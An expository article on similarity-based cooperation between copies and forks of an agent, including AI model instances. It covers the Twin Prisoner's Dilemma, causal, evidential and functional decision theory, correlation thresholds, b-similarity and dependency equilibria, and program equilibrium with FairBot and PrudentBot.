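# Similarity-based cooperation and degrees of logical correlation between diverging copies of an agent

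## Copies of an agent and the Prisoner's Dilemma between them

Similarity-based cooperation is cooperation between agents who help each other because they know that they decide alike. They have no contract, cannot punish each other later, and need not care how the other fares. Each reasons that a partner who thinks the same way will probably reach the same conclusion, so it should choose an option that goes well when both choose it. Philosophers and game theorists have debated this reasoning for half a century, mostly using human twins and imaginary replicas as examples. AI models can actually be replicated, since anyone who holds a model's files can run many copies at once, and those copies can end up dealing with each other. The copies are seldom exact, so two questions recur throughout the subject: how similar the agents must be for the reasoning to work, and whether the dependence between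 their choices comes in degrees at all.

### The game

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which historians usually credit to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the payoff table used here lists the agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
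|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a game has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever each player does best by defecting alone, second best if both cooperate, third best if both defect, and worst by cooperating alone.

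If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better by one point in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The partner faces the same payoffs, so two players who follow this argument both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Each player can follow the dominance argument knowing only its own payoffs, without trusting the other player or knowing anything about its reasoning.

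When the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated, as in the hundred rounds Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play, the incentives change because players can reward and punish earlier moves. The puzzle about copies concerns a single round.

### Playing against a copy

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays a single round against a copy of itself. Both know they are copies, and they cannot communicate. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

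If the copy is perfect, both players make the same choice, so they can only get 2 points each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. That seems to make cooperating the right choice. But the copy is in another room, where the agent can't affect it, and whatever the copy does, the agent earns one point more by defecting. Which argument one accepts depends on what one thinks the purpose of a choice is, and three theories of rational choice give different accounts of that purpose.

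Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should judge an act only by what it causes. The agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, so the agent should assign the copy the same probability *p* of cooperating whichever option it considers. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is worth one point more for every value of *p*, so under CDT the agent should defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the twin cooperates but does not cause the twin to do so.

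Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should judge an act by what one should expect given that one performs it. Here the agent uses two probabilities where CDT uses one: the probability that the copy cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and the probability that it cooperates given that the agent defects. For a perfect copy, these are 1 and 0. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so the agent should cooperate. With a less reliable copy, the two probabilities are closer together and the advantage of cooperating is smaller.

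Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), the view that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed. A decision function is the rule that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and yields an action. The agent and its copy run the same function, so an agent following FDT does not consider a case in which it defects and its copy cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares have their agent say, "The question is how this very course of reasoning should conclude." The agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so it cooperates.

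### A dispute that is still open

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) connected the twin case to Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the person would take only that box. Lewis pointed out that one good way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of them in a replica of their situation and watch. A fellow prisoner who thinks the same way is such a replica, and whether the first prisoner gets the million depends on what the fellow prisoner does. The two puzzles are therefore the same, and anyone who cooperates with a twin for evidential reasons should take only the opaque box for the same reasons.

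Lewis held that defecting is rational "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", and however certain they are of deciding alike, because each would have done worse by cooperating, given what the other in fact did. Pairs of cooperators still get 2 each and pairs of defectors only 1, which causal decision theorists can explain with the answer the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for Newcomb's problem, that the situation happens to reward irrational acts. On this view, a rational person who foresaw the situation might well cultivate a disposition to cooperate beforehand, but the act of cooperating would still be irrational.

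Neither side has conceded. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) contains a new defence of defection, but for a pair of embezzlers who know little about how the other decides. The twins do know this about each other, so the argument applies more to strangers than to copies. On Lewis's position, no amount of similarity gives a reason to cooperate in a single round, so the question of how much is enough arises only for those who accept the evidential or the functional reasoning.

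### Two calculators and one sum

EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with a twin, but they disagree about which correlations matter, as the smoking lesion problem shows. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smokers then get cancer more often, and on the standard reading of EDT an agent who enjoys smoking should abstain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is plainly a mistake. Unlike a twin's choice, the presence of the lesion does not track how the agent reasons.

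They call the relation in the twin case subjunctive dependence. Two events are subjunctively dependent when they vary together because both depend on the same computation, even without causal contact. Their example is two calculators that each compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure what the other will show, although no signal passes between them. A shared history might explain this for two calculators on Earth, but it would not explain why a human calculator and an alien one on opposite sides of the universe would also agree. The calculators' colours are not linked in this way. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink, that is a coincidence, and the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the Parisian owner had bought a green one.

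An agent that follows FDT has to ask what would happen if its decision function returned a different output. For a fixed function on a fixed input, that is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. The relation itself also has critics.

The calculator example suggests that correlation comes in degrees. A cosmic ray might flip a digit, or the observer might misread the display, which makes the inference from one calculator to the other a little less safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a predictor's model of an agent is imperfect, or the agent is partly random, the interdependence weakens without disappearing. Nearly forty years earlier, Lewis similarly remarked that some replicas are more reliable than others and that even a poor one may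 have some predictive power. Neither remark provides a way to calculate how strong the subjunctive link is between two given programs.

### How one AI model comes to have forks

Unlike human twins, who never come close to the perfect case, AI systems can because of how they work. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay fixed while people use the model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) accordingly treats the model as an abstract function that does not change during a conversation. The context does change. It is everything an instance conditions on when it chooses, including its instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved memories and tool results. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use "instance"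 to mean the base model plus one particular run of preceding text.

Forks are two or more running instances that started from the same agent state and have since received different inputs or training. Even two people sending different first messages to the same model creates forks. Smolin and Wilder deliberately forked a model after letting it reason for a while, and found that beliefs shifted meaningfully as the reasoning went on.

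Stored memories make forks diverge further. Many deployed systems save notes from earlier sessions and put them back into the context of later ones, so an assistant that has worked for a law firm for months starts each new task with different notes than its sibling at a hospital, though their weights may still be identical. Later training changes the weights too. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an imagined agent that begins as one version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and over time receives new weights, a modified system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and new conversations. If its sibling received a different update, the two share an ancestor and perhaps most of their habits, but no longer have the same weights.

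People disagree about which of these things is "the agent". The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to one thread of memory. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundary: around the instance, the model or the persona. The game between forks doesn't depend on settling this question, but it does require each fork to pursue its own payoff.

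*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) includes the possibility that many deployments pursue a single objective. Suppose two forks both want only to maximize the sum of the two payoffs in the table. If the other fork cooperates, cooperating yields 4 and defecting yields 3. If the other defects, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 2. Cooperation is better in both cases, so there is no dilemma. The dilemma arises when the forks serve different people, such as a buyer and a seller whose bargaining agents run on the same model. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, observe that such pairings are already common, partly because users tend to choose from the same few leading models.

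### Exact copies, forks and lookalikes

The term "similar agents" covers several situations that need separate treatment, and the idea of a policy helps distinguish them. A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations into an action, or into a probability for each action.

Exact copies on identical inputs apply the same policy to the same observations, so their choices are certain to match if the policy is deterministic. For agents built on language models, Kundu and colleagues say this requires the same base model, quantization (the rounding that shrinks the weights to save memory), surrounding software and prompt. They judge that an agent will rarely encounter an exact copy of itself in practice. Even telling one instance that it is Player 1 and the other that it is Player 2 makes their inputs differ.

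Language models usually pick their words by a weighted random draw, so two perfect copies can also choose differently if their draws are separate. Two copies of a policy that cooperates half the time will agree in only about half of their games. Their choices are uncorrelated even though they share a policy, so someone who already knows the policy learns nothing about one copy's move from seeing the other's. Lewis allowed in a footnote that two prisoners might be alike precisely in tending to choose at random, in which case their likeness gives neither of them a reason to cooperate.

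Most forks are copies that receive different inputs, so they apply the same policy to different contexts. Whether their choices match depends on whether the difference in context affects the decision. A different date at the top of the prompt probably doesn't, but a long record of partners who promised to cooperate and then defected may well. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that in their preferred version of FDT an agent chooses a whole policy rather than a single action, and that this matters in some problems with several agents. Such an agent can consider what its policy should return for its own context and its fork's context together, but choosing "cooperate" for one context does not by itself determine the choice for the other.

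Some programs merely resemble each other, such as two models from one family, two forks after separate training, or systems from rival companies. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe two ways this can happen. The agents may share a process of creation, as AIs built on one base model do, or they may have arrived separately at similar solutions to a similar task. Similar internals are neither necessary nor sufficient for two programs to agree. Two calculators of quite different design agree on every sum if both work, while two networks with nearly the same weights could differ on the question at hand. Outward behaviour is also an imperfect guide, because two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, as *How to Count AIs* notes.

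The functional argument assumes one function with one output, so it lacks support when the agents are only similar. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) let their agent reason that its twin runs "a close approximation of" its own algorithm, then treat the two outputs as if they had to match. They admit that a full statement of FDT would need a notion of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work.

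*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant describe two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as though its decisions controlled both. They suggest that one idea is to treat exact copies as fully under one's "logical control", and to let that control "drop off sharply as logical correlation decreases" for approximate models and merely similar agents. Logical correlation here is the degree to which learning or fixing one program's output bears on what another program outputs. They then ask "But how does this work?" and leave the question open, giving no measure of the correlation between two programs and no rule for how fast control should fall as the correlation weakens.

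## How much correlation makes cooperation pay

An agent that follows EDT can partly answer Demski and Garrabrant's question by calculating from the payoff table how strongly its choice must correlate with its partner's for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff. Working out how strongly the two choices actually correlate is harder.

### The threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Let *q* be the probability that the partner cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *r* the probability that the partner cooperates if the agent defects. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r*. Cooperating is worth more when *q* − *r* is greater than 1/2.

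The difference *q* − *r* is the dependence coefficient, *b*. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a partner whose choice is independent of the agent's. The agent should cooperate if *b* exceeds the cooperation threshold, *b*\*, which is 1/2 here. The partner's overall rate of cooperation doesn't matter. If the partner cooperates 90% of the time when the agent cooperates and 60% of the time when the agent defects, *b* is only 0.3 and the agent should defect. If the figures are 55% and 0%, *b* is 0.55 and the agent should cooperate, even though the partner will then defect 45% of the time.

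In this table, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by one point and raises its partner's by two, whatever the partner does. Call the loss *c* and the gain *g*. A cooperating agent loses *c* for certain and raises its chance of receiving *g* by *b*, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *bg* > *c*, and the threshold is *b*\* = *c*/*g*. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the threshold, but a larger *g* for the same *c* lowers it. Kundu and colleagues work out two such tables, with thresholds of 1/5 and 1/10. The formula also applies to the million-dollar version of the game from Yudkowsky and Soares.

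| Payoffs: both cooperate, cooperate alone, defect alone, both defect | Cost | Gift | *b*\* | Required chance of a matching choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 75% |
| 5, 0, 6, 1 | 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 60% |
| 10, 0, 11, 1 | 1 | 10 | 1/10 | 55% |
| $1,000,000, $0, $1,001,000, $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 50.05% |

In the last row, cooperation pays even if an agent's own choice predicts its partner's only slightly better than a coin toss would. How similar the agents must be therefore depends on the payoffs.

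The formula applies only when the cost and the gift are the same whatever the partner does. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013), an economic study of how preferences evolve, gives an example with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 2 for cooperating alone, 7 for defecting alone and 3 for mutual defection. The cost of cooperating is then two points against a cooperator but one against a defector. The agent should cooperate when 3*q* − 4*r* > 1, and *b* alone does not determine whether this condition holds.

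### What the partner does when it does not follow suit

The last column of the table applies when the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *p*, whichever choice the agent makes. Then *q* = *p* and *r* = 1 − *p*, so *b* = 2*p* − 1, which exceeds 1/2 only when *p* exceeds 3/4.

Many people who do this calculation get 1/2 instead, because they assume that the partner copies the agent's choice with probability *p* and otherwise defects. In that case *q* = *p*, *r* = 0 and *b* = *p*. Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about what the partner does when it doesn't copy the agent. If it does the opposite, defection is more attractive, because a defecting agent has a 1 − *p* chance of exploiting a cooperator, which it doesn't have if the partner otherwise defects.

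Whether to cooperate with a partner described as 70% similar depends on what the partner does the other 30% of the time. If it does the opposite of what the agent does, defecting is better, worth 1.6 against 1.4 for cooperating. If it always defects in those cases, cooperating is better, because it is still worth 1.4 while defecting is worth only 1. Kundu and colleagues found that language models make both assumptions, but usually the second.

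Suppose that a third kind of partner follows the agent with probability *b* and otherwise tosses a coin. Half of the coin tosses match by luck, so its overall chance of matching is *b* + (1 − *b*)/2, which is 3/4 when *b* is 1/2. The thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4 therefore describe the same strength of dependence, but only the 3/4 figure includes lucky matches. Luck alone can produce a high rate of agreement. Two unrelated agents who each cooperate in nine games out of ten will agree in 82% of their games, even though *b* between them is zero.

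### An equilibrium for partly similar players

This section has so far modeled the partner as a pair of probabilities. If the partner also reasons about similarity, each player's choice has to make sense given the other's. Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept for this case. It applies only to symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and swapping the players' labels only swaps their payoffs.

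Suppose that everyone plays some strategy *s*, which may be a random mixture of actions. One player considers switching to another strategy, *s*′. In a Nash equilibrium, the player assumes that the others stay where they are. Here the player assumes that each of the others makes the same switch with probability *b* and stays with *s* otherwise. If no switch raises the player's expected payoff on that assumption, *s* is a *b*-similarity equilibrium. For two players the condition is

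u(*s*, *s*) ≥ (1 − *b*) · u(*s*′, *s*) + *b* · u(*s*′, *s*′) for every *s*′,

where u(*s*′, *s*) is the payoff from playing *s*′ against *s*.

In the standard table, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player who switches to cooperating expects 2*b*. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and a player who switches to defecting expects 3(1 − *b*) + *b* = 3 − 2*b*. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when *b* > 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when *b* < 1/2. At *b* = 1/2, both are equilibria, and so is every mixture of the two. A partner who doesn't also switch keeps defecting in the first case and keeps cooperating in the second, but the difference between the two conditional probabilities is *b* in both, so the threshold is the same as the earlier one.

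When *b* is 0, nobody follows and the condition is the ordinary Nash condition. When *b* is 1, everybody follows, so the players must be using whichever strategy gives the highest payoff when all of them use it. They all receive the same payoff, so this strategy also maximizes their total.

The restriction to a common strategy can lower payoffs. Alger and Weibull discuss a game in which two players get nothing if they choose the same action, while if they choose different actions, one gets 2 and the other 1. Perfect copies do best by randomizing evenly and independently, which gives each an average of 0.75, less than the 1 that the worse-off player gets when their actions differ. To choose different actions reliably, they need something external, such as a public signal that assigns roles.

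Between the extremes, Kundu and colleagues prove that in any *b*-similarity equilibrium, each player's payoff falls short of the best common outcome by at most *R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹), where *R* is the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs and *n* is the number of players. If a player switches to the best common strategy, all the others follow with probability *b*ⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise the player loses at most *R* relative to the best common outcome. In equilibrium, switching cannot raise the player's expected payoff, so the player must already be getting at least as much as switching would give.

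With *b* at 0.99, two players can lose at most 1% of the payoff range, and ten players nearly 9%. This calculation assumes that the partners follow independently. Ten instances of one model might well follow or fail together, and then the chance that all of them follow would be closer to *b*. The bound is also loose in many games. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, nothing is lost once *b* passes 1/2. Kundu and colleagues show that having no loss is common near *b* = 1, because the best common strategy remains the only equilibrium for all sufficiently high *b* if it is strictly best and small departures from it lower the payoff at least in proportion to their size.

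### Larger groups

In a public goods game, each of *n* players decides whether to put one unit into a common pool. The game multiplies every contribution by a factor α, greater than 1 but less than *n*, and divides the result equally among all players. A contributor gets back only α/*n* of its own unit, so a selfish player contributes nothing if the others' choices are independent of its own, although everyone would gain if all contributed.

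If each of the other *n* − 1 players follows suit with probability *b*, contributing brings the player α/*n* from its own unit and an expected *b*α/*n* from each of the others. The total exceeds the cost of one unit when *b* is above

*b*\* = (*n* − α) / (α(*n* − 1)).

With three players and α = 3/2, the version Kundu and colleagues use, the threshold is again 1/2.

The effect of group size depends on what stays fixed. If α stays at 3/2, each contribution is split among more people, and the threshold rises from 1/3 for two players to 0.63 for ten, approaching 2/3. If each contribution is instead worth half a unit to every member regardless of group size, as with a piece of free software, *b*\* is 1/(*n* − 1). This threshold falls from 1 for two players to 0.1 for eleven, so even a weak correlation can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile in a large group.

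Similarity may also differ from pair to pair. Universal contribution is then stable only if each player's similarities to all the others add up to at least *n*/α − 1, which is 1 in the three-player game. When two exact copies play with a stranger, the copies just meet this requirement, but the stranger's similarities add up to zero, so it keeps its unit.

### Games without a single threshold

In the Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt the stag get 5 each. A player who hunts it alone gets 0, and a player who hunts a hare gets 3 regardless. Mutual stag hunting is already a Nash equilibrium, so it requires no similarity. Mutual hare hunting is also a Nash equilibrium, with a lower payoff, but enough similarity rules it out. A hare hunter who switches to the stag expects 5*b* instead of 3, so mutual hare hunting stops being an equilibrium when *b* exceeds 3/5.

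In Chicken, cooperation rises gradually with *b*, without a jump. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. The only *b*-similarity equilibrium is for each to go straight with probability (1 − *b*)/(10(1 + *b*)). This probability is 1 in 10 for independent drivers (*b* = 0), 1 in 30 when *b* is 1/2, and zero only for exact copies (*b* = 1). As long as *b* is below 1, a driver who plans to swerve can gain by going straight very occasionally, because the other driver probably won't go straight at the same time.

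Every symmetric two-player game with two actions has a *b*-similarity equilibrium for every value of *b*, but a game with three actions may not. Kundu and colleagues construct a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1. If both players choose the same single action, each gets 1. A player who switches to the action that beats it gets 2 if the partner stays put and 1 if the partner follows, so switching is better on average for any *b* below 1. If both randomize evenly, each gets 1/3 on average. Switching to any single action then makes a tie more likely, so it is better for any *b* above 0. Other mixtures fail too, so the game has no equilibrium for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1.

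A less artificial example is the Traveler's Dilemma, a price war in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Jumping together from 2 to 5 becomes attractive once *b* exceeds 2/5, but undercutting any price above 2 by one remains attractive until *b* reaches 1/2. When *b* is between 2/5 and 1/2, no price is stable. Agents with intermediate similarity may therefore have no stable way to play, whatever they believe about each other.

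### A moral preference with the same formula

Kundu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied their formula before. For two players, somebody had. Alger and Weibull's 2013 paper describes an agent they call *homo moralis*, who chooses a strategy *x* against a partner's strategy *y* so as to maximize

(1 − κ) · u(*x*, *y*) + κ · u(*x*, *x*).

The first term is the agent's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does, which Alger and Weibull connect with Kant's instruction to act only on maxims one could will to be universal laws. The weight κ is the agent's degree of morality. With κ = *b*, a player considering a switch under *b*-similarity evaluates this same expression, so the two models have the same equilibria in every symmetric two-player game.

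The published results also agree. Alger and Weibull's solution for the hawk-dove game, a standard biological model of fights over a resource, gives Kundu and colleagues' formula for Chicken with the right payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 2, 7 and 3, agents defect up to κ = 1/4, cooperate from κ = 2/3, and in between cooperate with a probability that rises steadily. In the standard table, agents switch suddenly at 1/2 because the cost and gift are constant. When players can choose how much to contribute to a public good with diminishing returns, Alger and Weibull find that contributions rise smoothly with κ.

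The formulas are the same, but the agents have different beliefs and motives. *Evolution and Kantian morality* (Alger and Weibull, 2016) extends the idea to larger groups. Its *homo moralis* cares about what would happen if others acted as it does, but it has correct expectations about what they will do and does not think its choice makes them more likely to choose the same. An EDT agent with a high *b* may care only about its own points and expects to get more of them by cooperating.

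One can tell the two agents apart by showing them their partner's move. If the partner has defected, the EDT agent's *b* drops to zero, because nothing it does now is evidence about a move it has already seen, so it defects. A *homo moralis* with κ = 0.8 still values cooperating at 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting at 1, so it cooperates and gets a payoff of 0. A developer can train such a preference into a model directly. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on choices calculated from the *homo moralis* formula, and its behaviour moved towards those choices. The model acquired the moral weight from the training data, without any evidence that a partner was similar.

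An altruist adds some fraction of its partner's payoff to its own, and it cooperates in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma only if that fraction exceeds the familiar threshold of 1/2. But in the Stag Hunt, an altruist facing a hare hunter has no reason to switch to the stag, because the partner gets 3 either way. In the same position, *Homo moralis* switches once κ exceeds 3/5.

The condition *bg* > *c* has the same form as a rule from biology. William Hamilton argued in 1964 that evolution favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost to the helper. Alger and Weibull measure how much like tends to meet like by taking the probability that one's partner has a trait given that one has it oneself, and subtracting the probability given that one lacks it. This is the same measure as *b*, applied to inherited traits instead of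 choices. For siblings it is 1/2, because a child with a rare inherited trait has an even chance of sharing it with a brother or sister, while the siblings of children without the trait almost never have it. So siblings are exactly at the threshold in the standard table.

Alger and Weibull's main theorem is that evolution favours a κ equal to this measure. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* contains a counterexample to the theorem and a repair, but the match between the formulas does not depend on the theorem. The comparison with Hamilton is limited because a reasoning agent has to decide whether its own act is a reason to expect help, and the answer is disputed. Animals don't have to decide this, since natural selection depends on how carriers of a trait fare on average relative to everyone else.

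### Dependency equilibria

A *b*-similarity equilibrium takes the strength of the link as given and applies only to symmetric games. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) offers a more general treatment. It starts from a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every pair of actions and can contain any correlation between the players' choices. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player might take has the highest expected payoff conditional on that player taking it. If the players' choices are independent, a dependency equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels, 2022) describes the set of all dependency equilibria as the solutions of a system of polynomial equations.

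Spohn applies the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both dependency equilibria. There are also mixed equilibria, in which each player might cooperate or defect. Both actions must then be equally good, which requires *b* to be 1/2, and Spohn's mixed solutions all have that value.

In the pure cooperative solution, defection has probability zero, so the probability that the partner cooperates given that the agent defects is undefined. Spohn avoids this problem by treating the solution as the limit of distributions in which defection is very rare but possible. One can choose these distributions so that the rare defectors nearly always meet other defectors, and then defecting is worth 1 and cooperating 2. The same construction works in any two-player game, for any pair of actions that is at least as good for both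 players as some Nash equilibrium.

That makes the concept permissive. It identifies sets of beliefs under which cooperation is rational, but two particular agents still have to find out whether they are justified in holding them. The *b*-similarity equilibrium is narrower and more useful for that purpose because it makes a prediction from a given degree of similarity.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) extends dependency equilibria to players who are unsure of each other's values and circumstances. It applies them to cooperation between distant civilizations that can never interact, where each takes its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere do. The same probabilities can represent doubts about whether the others are similar enough and doubts about what they want. In one example, two kinds of agent can spend resources on each other's goals,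 and the value of resources grows with the square root of their amount. As each kind becomes less confident that the other exists elsewhere, the gains from cooperating shrink roughly with the square of that confidence. Cooperating can still bring some gain when the evidence is weak, but much less than one might expect.

### Whether a correlation is a reason to act

All of these thresholds assume that the agent should use conditional probabilities. A causal decision theorist rejects that assumption and effectively sets *b* to zero, however strong the actual correlation is. Kundu and colleagues accept that a CDT agent would defect at every level of similarity, and they present their equilibrium mainly as a description of how language models behave.

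The disagreement is easiest to see when the partner's choice doesn't always match the agent's. Suppose the partner cooperates 80% of the time when the agent does and 20% of the time when the agent defects, so that *b* is 0.6. Agents who cooperate average 1.6 points, and agents who defect average 1.4. The evidential theorist concludes that an agent who wants points should cooperate. The causal theorist gives Lewis's answer, that every cooperator would have got a point more by defecting against the same partner. The evidential theorist accepts this but replies that the agent doesn't know whether its partner will cooperate, and that its own choice is some of the best evidence it has.

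Leslie (1991) argues the evidential side more strongly in a reply to Lewis. He imagines having a double in the other half of the universe who does whatever he does. If he wants to kill a bird over there, he only has to throw a stone here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done". The argument has some force for a perfect double, but much less for a partner with a *b* of 0.6, because the agent can't guarantee what that partner does and can only appeal to average outcomes.

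Spohn tries to derive cooperation without giving up causal reasoning. He concedes that dependency equilibria look like "causal nonsense", as if each player's choice caused the other's. But the two choices may instead be correlated because a common cause produced both players' states of mind. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* takes up the obvious objection that game theory treats a choice as an intervention from outside the model. An intervention overrides the usual causes of an event, so a correlation that came from a common cause should vanish as soon as the agent chooses.

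Spohn responds by including the agent's own decision situation, with its beliefs and desires, in the causal model as one of the causes of the action. An agent that sees itself this way can treat its reasoning and its partner's as effects of a common cause. Treutlein therefore counts Spohn's theory among the variants of CDT that can recommend cooperation. But Spohn adds that the players remain free to break the link between them, in which case they defect. An agent that took this freedom seriously would need some reason to think its partner wouldn't use it.

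## Programs that cooperate with partners measured as similar

Spohn's players can break the link between them at the last moment, but a computer program playing on its owner's behalf cannot, because it does whatever its code specifies. Game theorists have used this to find ways to cooperate in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma without evidential reasoning. Each owner chooses a program, which responds to facts about the other owner's program.

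### Programs that read each other's code

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies programs that can read each other's full text. It starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A player can therefore submit a program that compares the two players' programs, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise.

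If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the partner defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium.

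The same method supports many other outcomes. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can get when the other player is trying to keep its payoff down, which in the standard table is 1. Tennenholtz's general program plays its own player's part in an agreed outcome if the texts match, and otherwise holds the other player to its minimax payoff. It checks which player it is acting for, so two identical texts can act differently. Any outcome that gives every player at least its minimax payoff can therefore be a program equilibrium. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Some of these outcomes are unequal, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time, which gives the first player 4/3 and the second 7/3.

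The exact-match program defects if its partner's text differs from its own by even one character. If one player adds a comment to the code, which has no effect on how the program runs, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls the equilibrium "highly fragile" for this reason. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, write that a population of such programs would split into cliques that defect against each other. Giving a program a list of approved texts would help only with partners its author thought of in advance.

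An exact-match test is either too loose or too strict for forks. A test that compared only weights would pass forks with identical weights, but they might still choose differently because their contexts differ. A test that also compared contexts would fail almost every pair. By contrast, two copies of the program that only compares texts are certain to act alike, because nothing else affects what they do.

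### Proving that the partner will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues wrote a program, FairBot, that searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. FairBot reads its partner's code and tries to prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the partner will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a partner that defects. The program doesn't simulate its partner because two programs that each simulate the other would never finish.

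When two FairBots meet, the search for a proof seems circular, because each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, resolves this circularity. Under the theorem, if a system of axioms can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate too. The axioms are strong enough to prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they also prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

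The argument doesn't depend on how the programs are written, so two FairBots cooperate even if they use different programming languages and different axioms. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators.

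Neither program needs its partner to be similar, only provably cooperative. This makes proof-based cooperation more robust than text matching but much more demanding. Barasz and colleagues concede that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial and that the computations might be intractably long. Critch extended the approach to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues checked many such results in Lean, a system for verifying proofs. They used mathematical arguments to work out what each program would do, because running the searches is impractical.

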